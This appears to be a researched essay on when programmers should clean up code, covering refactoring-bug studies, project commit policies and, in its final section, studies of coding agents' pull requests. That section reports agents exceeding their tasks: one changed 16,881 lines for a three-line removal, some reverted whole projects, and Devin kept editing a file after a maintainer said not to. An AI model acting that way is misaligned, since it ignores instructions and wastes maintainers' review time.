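### Refactoring and bugs

Debian's mistake was unusual. To find out how often refactoring introduces bugs, researchers have looked for links between refactorings and later bug fixes.

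Bavota and colleagues (2012) studied 12,922 refactorings in 63 releases of three Java systems: Ant, ArgoUML and Xerces. They found that refactorings of class hierarchies, such as moving a method from a general class to a more specific one, led to bug fixes more often than other kinds. But they detected the refactorings by comparing releases, so they couldn't tell whether a refactoring and a bug came from the same commit. They also didn't allow for the size of the changes.

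Di Penta, Bavota and Zampetti (2020), in *On the Relationship between Refactoring Actions and Bugs*, repeated the study commit by commit on the same three systems and 100 Apache projects. For each bug fix, they used `git blame` to find the last earlier commit that changed the same lines. They then checked whether this "fix-inducing" commit contained a refactoring.

They compared the two groups of commits with an odds ratio. In Ant, 187 commits had a refactoring in the same file as a later fix, and 1,981 commits with a refactoring did not. Among commits without a refactoring, 288 led to a fix and 11,823 did not:

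(187 / 1,981) / (288 / 11,823) ≈ 3.87

The odds were therefore almost four times as high for commits with a refactoring. But a refactoring in the same file may be unrelated to the bug, so Di Penta and colleagues separately counted the cases where the refactoring and the fix touched the same line.

| Projects | Odds ratio, same file | Odds ratio, same line |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3.87 | 1.63 |
| ArgoUML | 3.66 | 1.83 |
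| Xerces | 3.46 | 1.34 |
| 100 Apache projects (median) | 2.13 | 1.13 |

The link is much weaker when only bug fixes on the refactored line count, and only 28 of the 100 Apache projects showed a statistically significant difference by that measure. The first column probably overstates the risk, while the second may understate it because a refactoring can cause a bug that programmers fix on a different line.

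The kind of refactoring also matters. Compared with commits that lacked the refactoring, the odds ratio was 2.07 for extracting a subclass and 1.65 for extracting a class, but 0.65 for renaming a variable and 0.54 for renaming a method. Renaming "d2" therefore looks fairly safe. No category quite matches merging the five tax helpers, but the ratios for moving methods between classes range from 1.15 to 1.65.

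Di Penta and colleagues then read 384 of the fixes that shared a line with an earlier refactoring. They judged the refactoring responsible in 147 cases, or 38%. In the other 237, they found no evidence that it had caused the bug:

- In 68, the bug was already there before the refactoring.
- In 74, the bug came in with the same commit, but in lines that the refactoring hadn't touched.
- In 95, the commit mixed so many edits that the cause was hard to identify, though a link seemed unlikely.

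These judgements were difficult. Two people read each case, and they disagreed about 30% of them before they discussed the differences.

In one confirmed case, which resembles Chesterton's fence, an Apache Hive developer replaced an old data type for timestamps with a newer version. The code didn't make the reason for the old type clear until a later bug fix restored the type and added a comment that it was there for backwards compatibility.

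### Why the correlation is weak evidence

Programmers mostly refactor code they are already working on. If they edit one file fifty times a year and another twice, the first will probably have more refactorings, more bugs and more fixes, even if no refactoring causes a bug. They may also refactor a file because it has had bugs.

Commit size is a similar problem, because commits with refactorings tend to be larger, and larger commits lead to more fixes. When Di Penta and colleagues controlled for the number of added lines and for differences between projects, the odds of a commit leading to a fix were still 2.29 times as high if it included a refactoring. But they didn't control for how often each file changes or how complex it is, and they say their study doesn't establish causation.

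Di Penta and colleagues also checked only fixes that followed refactorings, so the 38% can't be applied to the whole dataset to show that most of the apparent risk is false. Their method may blame the wrong commit just as often when there was no refactoring, and correcting those errors would then lower the figures on both sides of the comparison.

Di Penta and colleagues also summarize Ferreira and colleagues' study of 20,689 refactorings in five Java projects. Code that programmers had refactored during other work was more likely to have bugs than code they had refactored separately. This fits the advice to separate cleanup from changes in behaviour, but the same doubts apply, because refactoring during other work happens in code that is already changing. Stronger evidence would come from teams that cleaned up randomly chosen files and left similar ones alone.

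The studies show that refactorings sometimes introduce bugs, and some kinds are probably riskier than others, but we can't tell from them how much risk a particular cleanup adds.

### Weak tests

Cleanup is riskier in code with few tests. Fowler accepts this and suggests adding a test or making a deliberate error. Before she merges the tax helpers, the billing developer could change one copy to return twice the correct rate and run the tests. If they all pass, they don't check that rate, and she needs a new test before she goes on. She could then run the same inputs, including a refund, through all five copies to see whether they agree.

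A deliberate error shows only whether the tests catch that particular error. OpenSSL's random number generator could have had thorough tests of its output and still failed. Fowler's advice therefore works well for a function with known correct answers, such as a tax calculation, but much less well where nobody has thought of what to test. If writing the missing tests would take longer than the cleanup justifies, the developer should leave the code alone.

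### One repair leads to another

Fowler's advice to let further repairs wait for another visit leaves it to the programmer's judgement when to stop.

A simple model shows why stopping is hard. Suppose each repair leads the developer to notice *r* further problems on average, and she fixes them all. The expected number of repairs from one starting point is

1 + *r* + *r*² + *r*³ + … = 1 / (1 − *r*)

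as long as *r* is less than 1. If *r* is 0.5, one repair becomes two. If *r* is 0.9, it becomes ten, and if *r* is 1 or more, she stops only when she runs out of problems. Each repair may take just two minutes, so no single decision looks unreasonable, but the total can be large. A limit on the total time therefore works better than asking whether the next repair is small.

In *Merciless Refactoring*, Shore (2005) describes a limit on cleanup for teams that use Extreme Programming, a method in which programmers often work in pairs. When a pair notices a problem in the code, they should decide within about an hour whether to fix it, based on how much the fix would improve the code, how much work it would take, whether the team is behind schedule, and how much time they have already spent refactoring that day. If they decide against it, Shore wants them to leave the problem without even writing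 it down, because if it matters, someone will notice it again and may know a better solution by then.

This works for a bad name that people see every week. It works less well for the tax helpers, because a programmer who opens only one of the five files won't see the duplication. It also fails for the half-second delay, since the next reader would have to investigate it from the beginning. A short note is probably worth writing in both cases.

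Shore was responding to Ron Jeffries, who thought that teams sometimes refactor too much and in the wrong places. The problems Shore saw most often were teams making small improvements inside individual classes while leaving duplication in the overall design, saving up their refactorings for occasional big sessions, or rewriting the whole system. Fowler also suspects that most teams refactor too little. Both advocate refactoring and are drawing on their own experience, so this isn't strong evidence. But making small improvements and leaving the duplication is a real danger under the boy scout rule, because a rename is enough to satisfy it.

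### Taste

Two programmers who disagree about what clean code looks like can keep undoing each other's work, for example by adding and removing Java's "final" keyword. For choices that hardly matter, such as indenting with two spaces or four, the team can pick a rule and let a formatting tool apply it. Most people would agree that "dueDate" is a better name than "d2". The arguments are mostly about cases in between, such as whether to split a long function.

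Measurements of refactoring's effect on code quality are mixed, so they don't settle these arguments either. Di Penta and colleagues cite work by Bavota and colleagues that often found no clear relationship between refactoring and measures of code quality. Di Penta and colleagues also report that 55% of the refactorings studied by Chavez and colleagues improved internal quality and 10% made it worse, a less favourable summary than the one Digkas and colleagues give. Bibiano and colleagues found that 51% of the groups of related refactorings they studied introduced code smells.

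An automatic tool removes some of the disagreement, but not the need for judgement. The Debian maintainer was acting on Valgrind's warnings, not his own taste.

### Who pays for the cleanup

A developer can reindent a billing file in seconds with a formatting tool. The reviewer then has to check the result, and colleagues editing the same lines on other branches may get conflicts when they merge. If three colleagues each spend 20 minutes on this extra work, the cleanup takes an hour of their time, and the developer may not know it.

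Fowler says teams with long-lived branches often discourage refactoring because it makes merging harder, and he takes this as a reason to be wary of such branches rather than of refactoring. That is reasonable advice for a whole team, but the billing developer can't change how her colleagues work in one afternoon. She can ask who has the file open and reindent it after they have merged.

Some teams also let only the owners of a piece of code change it. Fowler dislikes this rule because it gets in the way of small improvements, but owners may know about hidden dependencies, and they have to maintain the code afterwards. In the billing example, the other four copies of the tax helper may belong to other teams. If so, the developer should ask those teams before she merges the copies, and she may learn why one copy treats refunds differently.

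Di Penta and colleagues cite a study of 200 systems in which Vassallo and colleagues found that owners do most of the refactoring of their code. This doesn't help an owner when someone else decides to improve the code.

### Which objections apply to all cleanup

One objection applies to every cleanup, even one that is correct, tested and separate from other work: it makes work for other people. Somebody has to review it, and colleagues may have to merge around it. In rarely used code, many small cleanups will never save as much work as they create. One repair also tends to lead to another, which makes the amount of work harder to predict. This happens even to careful programmers, though a time limit contains it.

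Chesterton's objection applies to any removal of code that nobody can explain. Putting the deletion in its own commit makes it easier to undo but doesn't show that it is safe, and tests may not show it either. The objection no longer applies once someone can say what the code is for. Disagreements about taste also stop mattering once the team agrees on a rule.

The risk of accidentally changing behaviour is mainly an objection to cleanup that is untested, unreviewed or mixed into other work. Tests and careful review catch many such mistakes, and separate commits make the rest easier to find and revert. Some risk remains, and it is probably greater for merging the tax helpers than for renaming "d2".

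## Where programmers and projects disagree

The two norms are compatible in principle, because cleanup can go in its own commit. Xebia, a software consultancy, put both on one flash card. According to Xebia's *Leave the campground cleaner than you found it*, programmers should clean up every day but should not "pollute" their regular commits with cleanup.

The card leaves open whether anyone wants the second commit, how much of the file it may change, and who has to agree to it. Projects that review changes carefully give opposite answers.

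### Cleanup in the same change as a fix

At Google, a refactoring usually goes in its own changelist, so an author who fixes a bug in a class shouldn't also move or rename the class there. Google allows small cleanups, such as a better variable name, in the same changelist as other changes, and leaves the author and the reviewer to judge when a refactoring is large enough to make the review harder. The billing developer could therefore rename "d2" in the same changelist as the rounding fix, and her reviewer would read nine lines in one function.

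MetalK8s, a version of the Kubernetes system for running software across many servers, has a stricter rule. Its *Commit Best Practices* requires a separate commit for every cosmetic change, including renaming. The project also asks contributors to avoid small unrelated changes in the code they are working on, or at least to commit them separately. It gives as a good example a pull request that addressed three issues, each in its own commits. Two of the issues were similar, and the third made the other changes easier.

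Part of this difference comes from the unit of review. A MetalK8s contributor can put the fix and the rename in one pull request as two commits, which takes her about a minute. At Google a second commit needs a second review, which seems a lot to ask for six lines. But the unit of review can't explain the whole difference, because Chromium also uses changelists and asks for each to make only one type of change.

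Google's exception seems reasonable for a rename like this one. Renaming a variable looks like one of the safer refactorings, and if someone later reverts the fix, the team loses only a better name. But "small" depends on judgement, and an author who adds a small cleanup to every fix may not notice when they stop being small.

Projects also disagree about whether a fix and its test belong in the same commit. Google wants both in the same changelist. The Linux kernel's networking developers want both in the same patch series, but Linux kernel documentation discourages mixing them in a single commit. In the networking developers' example series, the test comes last.

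### How far the cleanup may reach

Martin's boy scout rule applies to the module, and Fowler wants programmers to repair distant code as well, because "another day often doesn't come". Others would clean up only the lines a commit already changes. Daniel d'Andrada proposed this for code style in March 2012 on a multi-touch software team's mailing list, with an exception for anything really ugly or big, such as a whole file indented with tabs instead of spaces.

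In the billing example, this rule lets the developer reindent her three lines but not the other 400. If the team reindented three more lines with each later task, the rest would take 134 tasks, or more than two and a half years at one task a week. Most programmers would return to the same frequently edited lines, so some of the file would never be reindented.

Projects also disagree about which style the three lines should follow. Git's developers expect an edit to match the surrounding code, even where that code departs from the project's overall style, so that each function stays consistent. The kernel's networking developers want new code to follow the latest guidelines even among badly formatted lines. They accept a mixture of styles for a while so that all the code eventually reaches the preferred format.

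Google's guide for reviewers allows an author to reformat a whole file, but only in a separate changelist sent before any functional change.

### Is cleanup alone welcome?

Git's maintainer, Junio Hamano, added a rule about style fixes to the project's coding guidelines. Under this rule, fixing style to prepare for a real change is good, but contributors should otherwise avoid "useless code churn", meaning edits that rewrite lines for little benefit. In support, the guidelines quote a January 2010 e-mail in which Andrew Morton, a senior kernel maintainer, wrote that once code is in the tree, fixing its style is "not really worth the patch noise".

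The same cleanup can therefore be welcome as the first patch of a series and unwelcome by itself. One reason is that a reviewer who is about to read a function for a bug fix benefits from clearer code right away. If the cleanup arrives alone, she has to learn the function just to check that its behavior hasn't changed.

Linux kernel developers take much the same position. According to the kernel's *Getting the code right*, developers treated the coding style as advisory for a long time, so a lot of existing code doesn't follow it. Some people send patches that only reformat this code, to learn the process or to get their names into the changelogs. Kernel developers regard pure style fixes as noise, though they consider it natural to fix the style of code while working on it for other reasons.

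The networking developers wrote down a more specific version in October 2024. They discourage simple cleanups that aren't part of other work because they think the churn outweighs the benefit. Their examples are fixing warnings from checkpatch.pl (a script that compares patches with the kernel's style rules), reordering a function's variable declarations, and converting code to "device-managed" functions, which release a driver's resources automatically. They don't discourage spelling and grammar corrections, perhaps because a reviewer can check one at a glance.

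In *docs*, the message of the commit that added this rule, Horman (2024) calls the topic subjective and says that current practice discourages more kinds of patches than the text describes. He wanted something that others could point to, since newcomers (and coding agents) can't follow an unwritten rule. Jakub Kicinski, a networking maintainer, later widened the first example to cover other trivial style warnings. He considers such warnings useful for new code, but calls fixing them in existing code "a waste of review time".

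Kernel developers do accept some patches that only clean up code. They routinely remove function arguments that nobody uses, and according to the documentation, copying the same code around the kernel has no value. They object to trivial patches and to some conversions that the networking developers don't regard as improvements. The networking developers have long been sceptical of releasing resources automatically, and they call the device-managed style merely acceptable.

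### Do separate style commits bury history?

Some programmers who care about commit history object to the usual advice to put style changes in their own commits. In a discussion on the Linux news site LWN, midg3t (2008, *Creating a Proper Path for Clean-up Patches*) argued that commits that change only spacing are noise at any time because they clutter the output of `git blame`. Midg3t would instead correct the spacing of a line or block when changing its code. Another reader, ekj, replied that separate patches for reformatting a function and adding an error check are sometimes easier to understand than one patch that does both.

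A third reader, khim, would drop the reformatting altogether if it obscured the patch. His company had hired someone for a task that should have taken a week or two. After a month, the new employee delivered a patch that changed 90% of the code to match the coding standards. The company let him go, and someone else redid the work. Khim's rule is that programmers must be able to answer for every line they touch, even if they only moved it two spaces. Ekj thought this amounted to never fixing style at all. He argued that style changes always make a patch harder to read, but that this may be worth it if the resulting code is easier to read.

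The 2012 mailing-list argument was about a similar choice. D'Andrada wanted no commits that only fix style, because they hide the commits that added or changed the logic. Douglas (2012), in *Policy on formatting fixes intermixed with code changes?*, answered that every project's history is cluttered whatever people do, and that searching it is always tedious. He cared more about the current state of the code than about its history.

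Both sides of this dispute appeal to `git blame`, and MetalK8s lists a more useful `git blame` among the reasons for separating commits. Both can be right. If the billing developer reindents 400 lines, `git blame` will point to her commit whether or not it also contains the fix, but if the reindentation has its own commit, a later reader can at least see from the message that they need to look further back. A separate commit is therefore better than a mixed one, and d'Andrada's complaint is a reason not to reindent those lines at all.

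Keeping `git blame` readable is a fairly weak reason to avoid indentation changes, which the command can ignore, and a stronger reason to avoid renames, which it can't skip as easily.

### Should the programmer ask first?

Fowler wants whoever sees a problem in the code to clean it up, without a plan or an assignment. If something discourages a programmer from a refactoring that would take a minute or two, he wants her to note it and raise it with the team no later than the next retrospective (a regular meeting about how the work is going).

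He names two practices that cause this friction, strong code ownership and the feature branch, on which a programmer builds a whole feature before merging it. He is mainly concerned that feature branches discourage refactoring, which complicates merging, particularly when the branches last more than a couple of days.

Better merge tools help, but they miss semantic conflicts, in which two sets of changes merge cleanly and the result is wrong. Suppose the billing developer combines the five tax helpers into one and deletes the old copies. Meanwhile, a colleague on a two-week branch adds a file that calls one of the deleted copies. Git reports no conflict because the two developers edited different lines, but the merged program fails when it reaches that call.

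Maintainers of large open-source projects worry about a shortage of reviewers' time. In *Conflict over a code*, a kernel developer who posts as viro (2015) wrote that this had been the bottleneck for more than a decade, not the supply of contributions or the ability to merge them. He was discussing a patch that people had treated politely and eventually accepted, but only after a total of four weeks without comment. He expected a serious crisis if submissions doubled. He wished newcomers would pick an area and read its code for bugs, which he thought more useful than "ten thousand first patch tweaking the amount of whitespace".

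The networking developers now also limit each contributor to 15 patches awaiting review for each of their two code trees. With a queue like this, even a correct cleanup patch takes up time that a reviewer could spend on somebody's bug fix. Fowler's advice assumes that the people who benefit from cleaner code also do the work it requires, which is more plausible for a team sharing one code base.

Google's reviewers treat a mess the author made differently from one she found. If her change adds complexity, they insist that she clean it up before submitting, except in an emergency. According to Google's guide, cleanup that is put off usually never happens because it gets lost among other work. If the change only exposes problems in the surrounding code and she can't fix them now, she should file a bug and assign it to herself, and she may leave a comment in the code that refers to it. This records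 the problem without requiring anyone to approve a solution yet.

The kernel relies less on permission than on making the author of a change do the work it creates. Any kernel developer may change an internal interface without owning it, but she has to justify the change, put it in a separate patch, and generally repair all the kernel code that it breaks. For a widely used function, this can mean hundreds or thousands of edits, many of which will conflict with other people's work. That much work gives a developer a strong reason to find out beforehand whether anyone objects.

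A pull request is enough to propose a small cleanup, since refusing a rename wastes only a few minutes. Larger cleanups, such as merging the tax helpers, are worth asking about first.

### What the answers depend on

In *When it comes to git history, less is more*, Brennan (2021) describes working under both policies. At a company where he used to work, a commit about ten years old had replaced every tab in the main repository with four spaces. This made the history harder to search, but he found it at most moderately frustrating. The company ran a web application, released new versions several times a day and quickly forgot the old ones.

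Brennan then began contributing to the Linux kernel. People advised him to start with style fixes but to keep them in drivers/staging, the part of the kernel for drivers that don't yet meet its standards. He resented this until his job became fixing bugs in kernels released years earlier. He had to copy each fix from the current code to the old versions, adapting it by hand if the surrounding lines had changed. He has seen fixes apply cleanly to versions ten years old, which he credits to the maintainers' reluctance to accept trivial patches. He still wouldn't impose the kernel's policy on the web application, which had no old versions to maintain.

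Cleanup makes it harder to move changes between the main code and a long-lived release or feature branch, because it makes the copies differ for no functional reason. A team with one version and short branches mostly avoids this problem.

Whether contributors are strangers also matters. At a company, the author of a cleanup will probably still be there next month to fix any mistakes in it, and will review her colleagues' work in turn. Google can tell her to assign a bug to herself because it can follow up with her. A maintainer who receives a first patch from a stranger can't count on that person to fix mistakes or review others' work.

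The less the tests cover, the more the reviewer has to check. Google requires tests even for a pure refactoring, and the author has to write any that are missing. The kernel is harder to test in full, and according to its documentation, the code for recovering from failures is probably "completely untested". Converting a driver to device-managed functions changes how it releases resources, including after some failures, so reviewers may have only their own reading of the code to rely on. This could be another reason the networking developers don't want such conversions done for their own sake.

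Code ownership has a less consistent effect. Google requires an owner's approval for changes but encourages cleanup, so ownership seems to discourage cleanup mainly where outsiders are not allowed to propose changes or where owners are slow to respond.

Almost all of these conditions make cleanup more burdensome for the kernel, while several made it easier for Brennan's web company. These few cases can't show which condition matters most, but they suggest that a project's rule on cleanup reflects its circumstances more than its programmers' taste in code.

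### The billing example under three sets of rules

The table shows how three projects' rules would apply to the billing work if the file belonged to each of them. "Inferred" marks a ruling that extends a general rule to a case the project's guidance doesn't address directly.

| Item | Google | Kernel networking | MetalK8s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding fix and its test | One changelist | Two patches in one series | One commit (inferred) |
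| Renaming "d2" | May go in with the fix | Own patch in the same series; unwelcome alone (inferred) | Own commit, or leave it out |
| Merging the five tax helpers | Own changelist, with tests (inferred) | Own patch with its own justification (inferred) | Own commit, or leave it out (inferred) |
| Reindenting 400 lines | Own changelist, before the fix | Unwelcome alone; at most the code near the fix (inferred) | Own commit, ideally in its own pull request |
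| Deleting the half-second delay | File a bug and find out what it does (inferred) | Own patch that explains why it is safe (inferred) | Leave it, or own commit with the reason (inferred) |

The projects differ most over the reindentation. Two would accept it as a separate change, and the third probably wouldn't want most of it even then. Google's order, with cleanup before the fix, would delay an urgent fix. A Google team would presumably send the fix first, because the guide already lets authors postpone other cleanup in an emergency.

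None of the projects' advice on cleanup covers a line whose purpose nobody knows, so all three rulings on the delay are inferences. Under each, deleting the delay counts as changing the code's behaviour until someone shows that it doesn't.

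## How coding agents' changes compare with people's

Projects wrote these rules for human contributors. Researchers have since compared coding agents' changes with people's, on identical tasks and in real pull requests. They have also tested whether agents can split a large change into single-purpose commits.

### Cleanup in fixes for the same issues

In *Refactoring Runaway*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared agents and people on the same 128 issues (bug reports and feature requests). The issues came from Java projects in Multi-SWE-bench, a benchmark that pairs each issue with the patch a person wrote to resolve it. They read all the issues and confirmed that none was mainly a request for refactoring.

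The agents' patches came from the benchmark's public records. Three agent frameworks, SWE-agent, OpenHands and Agentless, had each attempted every issue with twelve models: Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o, o1, o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen2.5-72B, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3 and two versions of Doubao-1.5. Tian and colleagues dropped empty patches, patches that didn't apply to the code, and two extreme cases, leaving 3,691 patches.

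They then ran RefactoringMiner on every patch. It found at least one refactoring in 21.43% of the agents' patches and 36.72% of the human ones. The agents' patches averaged 0.66 refactorings and the human patches 1.75. Every model refactored less often than people did, with rates from 11% for Doubao-1.5-pro to 29% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rate also differed by framework, at 26% for SWE-agent and 15% for OpenHands.

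Each agent patch has a human counterpart for the same issue, so Tian and colleagues could also count how often the two agreed:

| | Agent refactored | Agent did not |
|---|---|---|
| Person refactored | 398 patches | 942 patches |
| Person did not | 393 patches | 1,958 patches |

Agents refactored in 30% of their patches for issues where the person had also refactored, and in 17% of their patches for other issues. Some issues therefore seem to call for refactoring no matter who resolves them. But in half of the patches where an agent refactored, the person had resolved the same issue without refactoring.

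These percentages don't measure unrequested cleanup, because RefactoringMiner doesn't detect whether a fix needed the refactoring. In one issue, the Gson library sometimes ignored a setting called "nullSafe". To fix this, the agent had to pass the setting to another part of the library, and RefactoringMiner recorded the new parameter as a refactoring.

The agents' most common refactoring was to move an expression into a named variable, whereas people most often moved a block of code into its own method. Tian and colleagues also counted 73 kinds of refactoring in the agents' patches and 46 in the human ones, and they conclude that agents use a wider range. But the agents' sample was 29 times as large, so it would probably contain more kinds even if agents and people worked in the same way.

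The comparison has other weaknesses. The human patches had passed review, while the agents' were unreviewed drafts. Reviewers might have asked for unrelated cleanup to be removed or added, so review could have raised or lowered the human figure. The benchmark also stores each human solution as one patch, so cleanup counts as mixed in even if the author gave it its own commit. The sample has only 128 human patches, so the true human rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 28% to 45%.

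RefactoringMiner doesn't detect reformatting either. In the billing example, it could report the renamed variable and the merged tax helpers, but not the 400 reindented lines. The study also covers only Java, and its models date from 2024 and early 2025, so it can't show how much cleanup current agents do.

### A low average with a few enormous changes

Tian and colleagues also describe a pull request that is far from these averages. The issue asked for the removal of three lines of unused code, and the agent changed 16,881 lines across 89 files. In another case, an agent only had to lengthen a timeout in an unreliable test, but it changed so much else that a developer told it to "limit the changes to absolute minimum".

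The average can be low despite such cases because a patch that renames one variable counts the same as a patch that restructures 89 files. Suppose 100 people and 100 agents each fix the same bug. Thirty-seven of the people add 60 lines of cleanup each, for a total of 2,220 lines. Only 21 of the agents add any cleanup. Twenty of them also add 60 lines each, but the other adds 16,881. The agents add 18,081 lines in total, about eight times as many as the people, although any one agent was less likely to add cleanup.

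The benchmark had two similar cases, both from OpenHands with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Tian and colleagues removed as extreme. In each, the agent returned a whole project to an older version instead of only fixing an issue, changing 476 files in one patch and 111 in the other. RefactoringMiner wrongly counted these edits as 1,122 refactorings. Including both patches would raise the agents' average from 0.66 refactorings per patch to 0.96. Removing them makes sense when counting refactorings, but a maintainer who had asked for a bug fix would still have received them.

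So a project that accepts work from agents needs to know how often they add cleanup and how large the worst cases get. The study gives a fairly good estimate of how often older models add cleanup. It doesn't establish how large the worst cases get, because it includes the 16,881-line pull request only as an illustration and doesn't estimate how often such changes occur.

### Refactoring and code that doesn't compile

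Tian and colleagues also checked whether patches with refactorings were more likely to fail. After controlling for the difficulty of the issue, the AI model, the framework, the size of the patch and its overlap with the human solution, they found that patches with a refactoring had 0.42 times the odds of compiling. At those odds, an even chance of compiling would fall to about 30%.

Refactoring had no significant link with resolving the issue (odds ratio 1.09, p = 0.54), even though refactored patches failed to compile more often and a patch that doesn't compile can't resolve anything. Most of the extra compilation failures may have been in patches that would have failed their tests anyway, or the refactored patches that did compile may have done somewhat better than others.

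The kind of refactoring in a patch mattered more than whether the patch contained any. Patches that refactored methods had much lower odds of compiling (0.23) and of resolving the issue (0.22). Patches with refactorings that removed something, such as a parameter, had higher odds of both, but there were only 114 of them.

Refactoring a method can break a program, as one failed patch to a Java library shows. The task was to add a new way to call the library's "deserialize" method. Successful patches added a second version of the method with an extra parameter and kept the old one. The failed patch, from Agentless with Qwen2.5-72B, added the parameter to the existing method instead. The library requires every class of this kind to have the original two-parameter version, so the code no longer compiled.

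These links don't prove that cleanup causes the failures. In the Gson case, the agent (SWE-agent with GPT-4o) also pasted an unrelated test class over the beginning of a source file, which stopped the code from compiling. RefactoringMiner recorded this botched edit as a "Move Class" refactoring, so the links may partly come from the tool counting some damage as refactoring.

Tian and colleagues then built RefUntangle, a tool that tries to rescue such patches. A language model reads the issue and the patch, and decides whether each refactoring is necessary for the fix and whether it is safe. RefUntangle keeps refactorings that are both, marks necessary but unsafe ones for repair, and removes the rest. A model then rewrites the patch accordingly. They tested the tool once with DeepSeek-V3.2 and once with Gemini 2.5 Pro:

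| | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Patches with refactorings that the model assessed | 787 | 791 |
| Patches with an unnecessary or unsafe refactoring | 561 | 399 |
| Of these, unresolved patches that the model rewrote | 476 | 370 |
| Compiled before rewriting | 94 | 70 |
| Compiled after rewriting | 141 | 174 |
| Resolved the issue after rewriting | 6 | 16 |

The following percentages are averages over the two runs and cover only flagged patches that had not yet resolved their issue. The share that compiled rose from 19.34% to 38.33%, and 2.79% newly resolved their issue. The newly resolved patches were 0.2% of all 3,691 agent patches with DeepSeek and 0.4% with Gemini.

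The two models also flagged different shares of largely the same patches, 71% and 50%, and no large group of people checked their judgements. Tian and colleagues compared the rewritten patches only with the originals, but a model asked to repair the broken code without a list of refactorings might have fixed some of them too.

### Pull requests in real projects

Benchmarks use fixed tasks, but in real projects people choose what to ask agents for and what to merge. Three studies of real projects use AIDev, a collection of 932,791 pull requests by coding agents on GitHub. The studies identify the agent but not the model it used, and their data include nothing after November 2025.

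*Agentic Refactoring* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 14,998 commits by agents in 1,613 Java projects. OpenAI Codex made 89% of them, and Devin, Cursor and Claude Code made the rest. RefactoringMiner found 51,412 refactorings in 5,789 (39%) of the commits. These figures come from the latest version of the study, which reports 32,611 intentional refactorings. An earlier version, which Tian and colleagues cite, reported 15,451.

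Horikawa and colleagues call a refactoring intentional if the commit message states an intention to refactor. Such commits made up 26.1% of the total. The other commits contained 18,801 refactorings, 36.6% of all those found. They see this as a sign that agents refactor nearby code while fixing a bug or adding a feature, much as human programmers do.

The split depends on a list of 87 message patterns, which includes any word that begins with "fix", "add" or "chang". An agent that renamed "d2" in a commit called "Fix rounding in invoices" would therefore count as having announced a refactoring, so the true share of unannounced refactorings is probably higher than 36.6%. The opposite error is also possible, since the message of a commit that only refactors might match none of the patterns.

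The agents' announced refactorings were a similar mix to those in an earlier study of human programmers. Edits inside a method, such as renaming a variable, made up 27.6% of the agents' refactorings and 24.4% of the human ones. Variable renames alone made up 7.6% of the agents' refactorings and 3.3% of the human ones. The agents' refactorings slightly reduced the size and complexity of classes but did not consistently reduce the number of code smells.

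Horikawa and colleagues also cite a study in which agents refactored in 24.9% of pull requests and people in 14.9%. This doesn't necessarily contradict Tian and colleagues, who excluded issues that mainly asked for refactoring. The higher rate may mean only that people in real projects often ask agents to clean up code.

Ogenrwot and Businge (2026), in *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code*, compared 24,014 merged pull requests by agents with 5,081 by people and found that the agents' tended to be smaller. They measured the differences with Cliff's delta, which is 0 if neither group tends to have larger values and 1 if every value in one group exceeds every value in the other. People's pull requests tended to have more commits (0.54), touch more files (0.45) and delete more lines (0.45). The differences in added lines (0.28) and total changed lines (0.32) were smaller.

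The totals lead to a different result for commits. The agents' pull requests contained 440,295 commits, an average of 18 each, while the human ones averaged fewer than five. Both results can be true if most agent pull requests have very few commits and a small number have hundreds, but errors in the records could also have inflated the total. Ogenrwot and Businge don't explain the difference.

They also found that agents' descriptions matched their diffs at least as closely as people's did, by measures of textual similarity. But a high score doesn't rule out unannounced cleanup, since a description of the billing fix could closely resemble the diff and still omit the renamed variable.

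Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, found that the comparison depends on the agent. They studied Python projects with more than 100 stars on GitHub. From each period of a project's history, they drew equal numbers of merged pull requests by agents and by people, 2,275 of each in total. In the table, a positive Cliff's delta means that the agent's pull requests tended to have higher values than the human ones:

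| Agent | Files changed | Lines changed | Commits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | More (0.26) | More (0.29) | No clear difference |
| Devin | No clear difference | More (0.27) | More (0.34) |
| Cursor | Slightly fewer (−0.13) | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Codex | No clear difference | Slightly fewer (−0.10) | Fewer (−0.26) |
| GitHub Copilot | Fewer (−0.19) | Fewer (−0.17) | More (0.17) |

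In this sample, Copilot made smaller changes than people did but Claude Code did not, perhaps because people gave the two agents different kinds of work. It is therefore not safe to generalize that agents make smaller changes. Agents' pull requests were about as likely as people's to introduce bugs, or less likely, and most of the differences were not significant.

Jiang and colleagues also cite a finding that agents' patches on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of issues from Python projects, were twice as large as the human ones. This seems to conflict with agents' smaller pull requests, but agents may write more code than people for the same task and still open smaller ones, because people give them smaller tasks.

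All of these size comparisons for real projects leave out pull requests that maintainers rejected, including any rejected for changing far too much. In the Python projects that Mazloomzadeh and colleagues studied, maintainers rejected 23% of the agents' pull requests.

Before merging a pull request, a reviewer may have had to ask the agent to remove unwanted changes. In one case, Devin edited a file that had nothing to do with its task. The maintainer wrote, "Don't edit this file at all", and when the next version still contained some of the edits, he asked for a full revert. He merged the pull request only after Devin had undone them. The final diff wouldn't show the unwanted edits or the time he spent on them.

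### Can agents divide a change into commits?

An agent that mixes cleanup into a fix may still be able to separate the two afterwards. *AtomicCommitBench* tests this with 800 cases from ten Python projects. Each case is the combined diff of two to eight consecutive commits by one developer, never more than 48 hours apart. The agent sees this diff but not the original history.

The agent sorts hunks, which are unbroken blocks of changed lines. Half the cases had 12 or fewer hunks. Sorting the hunks by file isn't enough, because in 35% of cases at least one file contained hunks from different commits, and 60% of the original commits touched several files.

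The score for matching the developer's grouping is 1 if the groups are identical and about 0 if they match no better than chance. The score for confining test failures is the share of failures that appear when the researchers undo one particular commit but not when they undo any other. If a single logical change is spread over two commits, undoing either may break the same test, which lowers the score. The researchers could calculate this score for only 151 of the cases.

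| Who divided the change | Match with the developer's commits | Failures confined to one commit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in Codex CLI | 0.46 | 0.92 |
| GLM-5 in Claude Code | 0.43 | 0.87 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 in Claude Code | 0.31 | 0.83 |
| Kimi K2.5 in Claude Code | 0.29 | 0.78 |
| A simple rule of one commit per file | 0.34 | Not reported |
| The original developers | 1 (by definition) | 0.92 |

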